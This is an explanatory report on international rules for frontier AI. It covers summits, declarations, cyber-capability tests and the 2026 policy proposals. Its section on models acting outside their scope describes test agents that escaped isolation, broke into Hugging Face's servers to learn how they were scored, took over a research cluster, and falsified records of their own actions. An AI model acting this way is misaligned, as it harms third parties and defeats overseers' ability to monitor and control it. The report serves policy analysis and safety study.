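# Common international rules for frontier AI: multilateral guardrails against cyber and geopolitical risk

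## What common rules for frontier AI are, and how the idea developed

Common rules for frontier AI are requirements that several countries adopt together for developing and releasing the most capable AI models. Politicians often call them guardrails. Most proposals would require developers to test a model before release, guard it against theft, report serious incidents and let outsiders check the results. As of early December 2026, no binding global agreement of this kind exists. Since 2023, governments and companies have instead produced declarations, voluntary commitments and technical guidance, and a few jurisdictions have passed their own laws.

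### Frontier models, and rules on development or use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a description of frontier AI in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", and some narrow systems, built for a limited purpose, that could cause harm. Six months later, companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul used nearly the same wording but left out the narrow systems. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of their text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

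Both definitions are relative and contain no numerical threshold, so what they cover changes whenever a developer releases a better model. That is workable in a declaration but harder in a law, because a company needs to know before it trains a model whether a duty will apply.

A rule on use governs what a hospital, a bank or a private person may do with a finished model. A rule on development applies to the company that builds the model, before any customer has used it. *Responsible capability scaling*, part of a UK government paper on safety practices for frontier developers, gives a reason to start that early: merely building a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system leaks, is stolen, or misbehaves while the company is using it internally. A thief would want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, and a thief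 is unlikely to obey a rule on use.

Rules on development can reach a long way back. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists things a developer could report about a training run:

- its expected start and end dates
- the computation it will need, in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps)
- the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains
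- the capability the company expects the model to reach, and how it will monitor risks along the way
- where the computing cluster stands and who owns it

A company would probably regard much of this as a trade secret, and a rival state would want it. Countries are therefore likely to find it harder to agree on rules for developing AI than on rules for using it.

### Who makes the rules, and how firmly they bind

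A rule is multilateral when many states make it under a process open to others. The usual venue is the UN, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined discussions on the issue, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

Minilateral rules are made by a small, chosen group. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process. Such a text can reach well beyond the countries that drafted it. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports that the process's "Friends Group" has about fifty countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

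Two states can also deal with each other directly, or bilaterally. In June 2025, Canada and the UK agreed on a partnership between their AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). In arguments about global rules, though, "bilateral" mostly refers to the United States and China.

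Under corporate self-regulation, companies set their own rules, alone or through an industry body. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, the company verifies the identity of people who want its models' more advanced capabilities, monitors what they do and can withdraw their access. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the weakness is that each provider picks its own criteria for who counts as a trusted user, and no independent body oversees the choice.

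Rules from any of these channels can be more or less binding. The weakest form of commitment is a declaration, a public statement of shared intent such as the one from Bletchley. Signatories that ignore it risk only embarrassment. A technical standard, such as the international standard ISO 27001 for managing information security, describes a practice in enough detail for an auditor to check whether a company follows it. Companies adopt standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Binding law imposes enforceable duties, as the EU's AI Act does on developers within its scope.

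Standards bodies can turn a principle from a non-binding declaration into a technical requirement, which a legislature can then make compulsory. Supporters of declarations usually hope this will happen, but a declaration doesn't guarantee it.

### Two texts from November 2023

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China were both among the signatories of the resulting declaration. The signatories said that many AI risks are international by nature, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

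The Bletchley signatories only encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The governments themselves promised to build a shared body of evidence and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which they accepted might differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration gave states a common description of the problem, but it set no thresholds, inspections or penalties and left each state free to choose its own rules.

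Four major developers voluntarily agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) this access by late April 2024. The claim rests on that one report, but if it is correct, the institute had no agreed penalty to impose.

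Later the same month, on 27 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a far more practical document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 18 countries, including the UK and the US, endorsed it. The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, presented the guidelines as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. "Globally" is an overstatement, because no agency from China, India or Brazil endorsed them, though all three countries had agreed to the Bletchley text weeks earlier.

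The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

- **Design.** Developers work out who might attack the system and how. They treat any model they import as untrusted code, restrict the actions an AI component can set off, and make users opt in to riskier capabilities.
- **Development.** They vet their suppliers, protect models, data, prompts and logs as valuable assets, and document where the training data came from.
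- **Deployment.** They control access to research and training systems as well as to the finished product, and they defend against people who try to reconstruct a model by querying it. They compute cryptographic fingerprints of the weights as soon as training ends, so that others can check that a copy is genuine. They release a model only after security tests, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.
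- **Operation.** They log inputs, watch for changes in the system's behaviour, treat major updates as new versions, and share what they learn with others in the field.

Nearly all of this advice is about protecting AI systems from attackers. A few lines, such as the advice to prevent malicious use, address harm that people could do with the systems. The agencies wrote for providers of any machine-learning system, not just frontier models.

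The agencies "recommend" and "urge" but impose no requirements, and a disclaimer frees them from liability for any damage that follows from using the document. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US secretary of homeland security, called the guidelines a historic agreement. *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), an article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, instead describes them as common-sense suggestions that repeat long-held security precepts. That description seems fair, but the guidelines are still useful because agencies from eighteen countries endorsed the same list of precautions, which a later negotiator could use as a starting point.

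### Seoul, 2024: the companies promise thresholds

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the first of these texts to contain a promise to stop. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

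Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. These rules govern development itself and go well beyond the Bletchley text.

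However, each company set its own thresholds. The signatories agreed that thresholds should have input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one, but they did not name anyone to make that assessment. A company could in principle set its threshold so high that no model would ever cross it. The main check was that companies had to explain their choices publicly, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information. They could also change their approach later if they gave reasons.

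Governments took a step towards common thresholds in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on international cooperation, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. China sent representatives to the summit but did not adopt the declaration. On the second day, ministers from a wider group agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but they set no limit that companies had to respect. They also recognised that a frontier model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records.

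Several people who welcomed the company commitments saw them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who was then heading an international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

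### 2025: growth and competition

Those measures did not arrive the following year. The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025 and issued a *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025). They committed to faster adoption of AI in public services, help for small and medium-sized firms, work on AI's energy demand, and partnerships with developing countries, but set no rule for frontier models. The statement presents even the Hiroshima process, which had produced the code of conduct for developers, mainly as a way to give small firms the confidence to buy and use AI.

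The G7 leaders were still interested in AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted their summit commitments on the subject and found 24 at Charlevoix in 2018, of which 21 dealt with risks. There were six at Hiroshima in 2023, 25 in Apulia in 2024 and 47 in Alberta, more than a third of all commitments made there. The group concludes that the leaders deliberately moved the emphasis away from risks in the Alberta commitments.

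Shamir and Khullar see the summit as part of a wider shift. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They suggest that fast progress may have been one cause, because governments saw how capable the models were becoming and wanted to profit from them before others did. They think the shift was a mistake. A company can train a system in one country and deploy it in another, and the damage may fall on a third. A purely national policy can't easily deal with that.

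Their evidence is uneven. Withdrawing a directive means that a proposed rule will not exist, but a new name is weak evidence about an institute's work. The Bletchley and Seoul texts also stayed in place. However, nobody could enforce them, so they depended on political attention, which was shifting elsewhere in 2025.

### 2026: heads of government take up the subject

The idea returned after models had shown strong cyber abilities and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had broken into real organisations' computers. In September 2026 twenty-two political leaders, most of them heads of state or government, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing systems that had gained unauthorised access in the real world. The United States and China did not sign, and the call is not binding, according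 to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The break-ins are also relevant to whether rules should cover development or use. According to Biometric Update's account of the main cases, all of them happened during testing, before the systems had reached customers, so a rule that covered only customers' use would have come too late to prevent any of them.

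## The cyber and geopolitical risks the rules are meant to reduce

A frontier model can damage other people's computer systems in three ways. Someone can use it to carry out an attack, it can attack a system that nobody told it to touch, or a thief can copy it and run it without the developer's controls. Each needs its own kind of rule, because checks on customers don't stop a model from misbehaving during testing, and a developer can't monitor a stolen copy. There are careful tests and some official warnings about misuse, one very well documented case of models acting on their own, and only indirect evidence about theft.

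The geopolitical risks partly follow from the cyber risks. A government that suffers a cyberattack has to work out who was behind it. A country that relies on foreign models can also lose access to them suddenly.

### People misusing a model

Breaking into an organisation's network and taking it over requires many steps, and few people can do all of them. A model that performs the steps itself would let less skilled people attempt attacks that are now beyond them, and let skilled attackers go after more targets at once. It could also shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, leaving the software's owners less time to install a fix.

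AISI built a test of the whole sequence, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

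A month later the results were stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could partly be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for models from two companies finishing an exercise that no model had finished before April.

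AISI also tests models on shorter tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the two newer models then exceeded that trend. The estimates are uncertain for the longest tasks, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

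The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The networks are small and have no security staff or defensive software, and the model starts with access to them. The model also isn't penalised for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder might be thrown out after a few steps. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as modestly better on cyber benchmarks.

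The finding is limited, but it matters because weakly defended systems are common. Olivia Shen, a security specialist at the University of Sydney, told CNN that large corporations would be better prepared, but small and medium-sized businesses that had underinvested in security would be "like sitting ducks", according to Scripps News.

She was responding to a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six of their cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to surpass what industry was planning for and to transform both attack and defence within months. The statement contains no test results or incidents, so its weight depends on how far one trusts the signatories and the intelligence they see. The agencies advise organisations to connect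 fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in, and rehearse for a breach, and they acknowledge that none of this is new. They addressed the statement mainly to business leaders and did not propose any limit on the models.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, so it isn't clear how many attacks there were, how serious they were or what the AI contributed. The number of reports can also rise because organisations have started to look for signs of AI.

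The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham also mentioned an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had forced services offline the week before. He said its speed and character indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible. The November figures are consistent with the Five Eyes warning but too vague to confirm it.

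### Models acting outside their authorised scope

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody wanted. Developers train agents to keep trying when a task is difficult, so an agent that can't reach its goal by permitted means may try others, including breaking into someone else's computers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

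The attack grew out of an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed environments, with some of the company's usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

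From 8 July, agents that were stuck got around the isolation, reached the internet and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the work, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

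The agents were trying to pass the test and had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

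Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained some internal data and login credentials for the company's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a serious breach for Hugging Face, but far from a catastrophe. The agents also accessed other outside services, and between 13 and 19 July they took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

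Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled the July alert did not understand how important that was.

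The two reports are unusually detailed, but neither is fully independent. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because they had so much material, they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the number of agents and messages is approximate. The account of the damage comes from OpenAI, and the outside researchers did not check it.

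The case also doesn't show that a released product would behave the same way. OpenAI says the research model was never meant for release and that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards didn't protect Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

### The UN panel's two explanations

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the intrusion. The panel's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't count on being able to steer an AI agent, keep it within limits or shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that loss of control requires an agent with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it do so.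 He said all of these had now come together in a real system.

The UN panel's default explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity while its models improved faster than its safeguards. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. If that explanation is complete, the remedies are familiar, and governments could borrow from aviation or medicine, where incident reporting and outside scrutiny are routine.

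The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Greater capability would make the problem worse, because such an agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. A developer could then comply with a rule requiring today's safeguards and still lose control of a later model that understood those safeguards and planned around them.

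The investigation by Wijk and colleagues gives some support to this concern. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Both explanations can be true. OpenAI could have stopped the agents with better security, but gaps in its security do not explain some of the agents' behaviour.

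The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. That seems a reasonable conclusion from a single case, in which people took more than a week to notice what the agents were doing but did eventually stop them. Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with the panel, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026).

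### Theft of a model

A developer can refuse a customer's requests, watch for suspicious use and close the account, but it can't do any of this to someone who has stolen the model's weights. Nor can it recall the stolen copy. The thief can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A government that stole a model would avoid much of the cost of developing one.

The evidence that an outsider could steal a model is indirect. The agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters in July showed that an intruder could get deep into a leading developer's systems before anyone reacted, which falls well short of showing that an outsider could take a model. OpenAI did treat its weights as something to protect, quarantining those of the research model responsible for most of the attack and promising tighter control over access to weights in general.

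How much someone would gain by stealing a frontier model depends on what is available for free. In its cyber tests, AISI found that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, stealing the best model gives a thief a head start of several months over people who simply wait. That could still be valuable to a government or a criminal group while defenders have not yet fixed the flaws that the newest models can find. Protecting weights would therefore delay the spread of these abilities but not prevent it.

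### What the same models do for defenders

The ability to find flaws also helps the people who have to fix them. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. The Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to use AI to find weaknesses, spot unusual behaviour and respond to incidents.

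Sceptics go further and argue that the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against a slower rise in attacks, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and many victims never disclose attacks publicly. Burnham's November figures, though flawed, came about five months after the sceptics made their case.

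Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on whether flaws are fixed before they are exploited. Once a model has found a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. But defenders can examine their code before they release it, and AI developers can give them early access to new models. Large software companies are better placed to use these advantages than a small hospital with old equipment and no security team.

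This makes it hard to write a good rule. A ban on models with strong cyber abilities would take them away from defenders in the countries that obeyed it, while attackers elsewhere could turn to open-weight models a few months later. The evidence better supports rules about who gets access, in what order and with what monitoring.

### Mistaken attribution and fast escalation

After a serious cyberattack, a government has to decide who carried it out before responding. Investigators usually look for a group of people with a motive. When an AI agent acts on its own, there may be no such group, and the company that runs the agent may not know about the attack.

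Hugging Face was in this position on 16 July. It announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. If asked on 15 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI could have sincerely said no and been wrong.

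This caused little trouble between the two companies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. A similar incident between rival states could be worse. If the agents had broken into a defence ministry and investigators had traced them to a company in a hostile country, that country's government would have denied involvement, and its denial would have looked like a lie.

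The speed of AI attacks adds to the danger. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Officials who feared that an attack was still spreading might feel pressed to retaliate before anyone had reconstructed what happened. It can also be hard to identify the attackers. After the attack on Britain's work and pensions department, the government had reason to think that AI was involved, but it couldn't tell from this who was responsible, since many people can use similar tools.

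Escalation of this kind is still hypothetical. Governments can also trace attacks better than most companies can, and they can choose to wait. But the basic problem comes from a real case, in which neither the victim nor the source knew what had happened for about a week. A channel for reporting incidents quickly across borders would help only if developers also noticed them quickly. The UN panel sees a wider danger that a local failure could spread across organisations and countries, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

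Warnings about AI can also worsen international rivalry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. A government that does not trust the United States could easily see a proposal for common safety rules as a pretext for the same aims.

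### Dependence on foreign models, and the order of June 2026

Most countries can't build their own frontier models. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Other countries mostly use models that foreign companies designed and can switch off. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a UN statement that AI can leave communities dependent on systems that others built without them in mind.

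The United States showed how abruptly such a supply can stop. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Its other models stayed available.

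A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

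The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, its public model (a "jailbreak"). It disputed that this justified the order. In the demonstration it reviewed, the method was used to find a few minor, known flaws, and the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

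Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and the government may have had information that it didn't share. Without a published explanation, outsiders can judge the procedure but not which side was right about the risk. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Dozens of cybersecurity researchers, AI entrepreneurs and executives made a similar request in an open letter that month, and said security teams needed to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries.

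The order also affected defenders in friendly countries. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments. Ten days after the order, the Five Eyes agencies, two of them American, were urging organisations to use AI to defend themselves. Anthropic and the administration were still meeting to resolve their dispute when Scripps News reported on that appeal.

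This gives countries that depend on foreign models a reason to want common rules on when a government may cut off access, what evidence it must show and how much notice foreign users get. They would also want some assurance that their own security agencies could keep working. Such rules may give little protection, because governments rarely give up the right to act on national security grounds, and the order of 12 June was issued on those grounds.

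## The main government proposals and what each would require

Between September and November 2026, governments and the UN put forward five proposals for common rules. Three are finished, signed texts: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration. The other two, António Guterres's request for a UN framework and Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact", are invitations to negotiate. None creates a legal duty for developers or states. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would have developers do, and the San Francisco text is mostly about keeping AI technology out of hostile hands rather than making the models themselves safe.

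### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September. The full text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, is less than a page long and contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
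- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (levels of measured ability, for example in cyberattack).

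The leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not promise to pass any laws, although the request uses the word "mandatory". A testing requirement in a company's own protocol binds its staff, but the company can rewrite it later. Only a legislature or regulator could make testing mandatory in the usual sense. The leaders also did not specify how much access is enough, who counts as a qualified evaluator or what should happen when a model does badly.

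A duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the incidents that prompted the Call. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the model that carried out most of the break-in was never meant for release. A rule to prevent such incidents would have to cover how developers run their tests, including how they isolate the models. Independent evaluators might have noticed that OpenAI's isolation was weak, but only if the company had let them examine the test environment as well as the model.

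The third request is the most ambitious, but some press coverage overstated it. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss financial site cash.ch, described an institution that would set binding standards, but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) describes UN members as working toward establishing the institution, though the leaders asked them only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times is more careful, noting that the Call creates no agency or global testing regime and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting of states.

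A News also reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The comparison suggests that the institution would have its own inspectors, like those the IAEA sends to nuclear sites. But "enable verification" could mean much less, such as publishing methods for others to use. When a model crosses a threshold, the institution would only bring governments together. The leaders did not propose giving it the power to stop a developer.

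Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to pursuing a worldwide agreement because it would take years to negotiate and companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He would rather see the EU and the US government enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and make developers liable. He thought the prospect of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible conduct.

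He is right about the time, and his criticism is particularly awkward for one signatory, Ursula von der Leyen, because she heads the European Commission, which already has powers over developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. However, enforcement in Brussels and Washington would do little for the other signatories. Kenya or Singapore can't make the United States prosecute an American company, but a common agreement would at least give them a say. The Call doesn't prevent governments from enforcing existing law while they negotiate.

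The 22 people who signed at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The broad list also includes Australia, Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and the text remains open to leaders of other countries. Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign at the launch, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that did. The leaders were mostly asking for control over models that companies build in other countries.

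### Guterres's request for a UN framework

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its wording about a new institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days earlier, he had named three existential threats, the climate crisis, deepening inequality and "runaway artificial intelligence", and had warned against a race to the bottom on AI safety.

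In November he asked for a multilateral framework within a year. That sets a deadline, which the Call lacks, but leaves the framework's contents open. A secretary-general can propose a framework, but member states would decide what developers had to test or report, and whether anyone could penalise those that didn't.

The UN's appeal is that its members include the United States, China and the many countries that belong to neither the G7 nor the G20. Guterres can also build on the UN's Global Dialogue, where governments already meet, and its scientific panel, which he looks to for evidence about AI's benefits and risks, according to Asianet Newsable. Neither body can impose rules. A year is also very little time for more than 190 governments to agree on anything demanding, so a framework finished on time would probably consist of general principles.

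### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November, held in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency, reports about fifty participants. They included leaders of eight foreign countries, the US treasury secretary, officials from the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and executives from seven AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

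Far fewer governments signed than took part. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also lists Microsoft.

The developers and governments that signed jointly promised to establish a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models, drawing on an existing international network of government AI institutes. The evaluations would focus on loss of control and on malicious use, especially in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents,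 and to study whether they need a dedicated international mechanism for this.

Other promises apply to one side only. According to ABC Color, developers agreed to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- make it possible for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models
- set up mechanisms for interrupting a model's operation
- strengthen their internal oversight

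Governments plan to open secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also committed to clarifying who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders, so that victims have some protection and companies know their legal position. The Call for Control does not address liability.

All this is more specific than the Call for Control, and companies have accepted it. The repository could be especially useful to governments that can't test frontier models themselves, because standard formats would let them compare one company's model with another's. Its usefulness depends on who decides which results are sensitive. Foreign security agencies would most want to read detailed results on how well a model attacks computer networks, and developers would have good reason to withhold them.

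Under the shutdown promise, a developer that can interrupt its model still has to decide to do so. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the Hugging Face attack, but staff let them continue after a warning in June and resume after another in July. To be effective, the promise would need to specify which signs require a shutdown and who must approve a restart.

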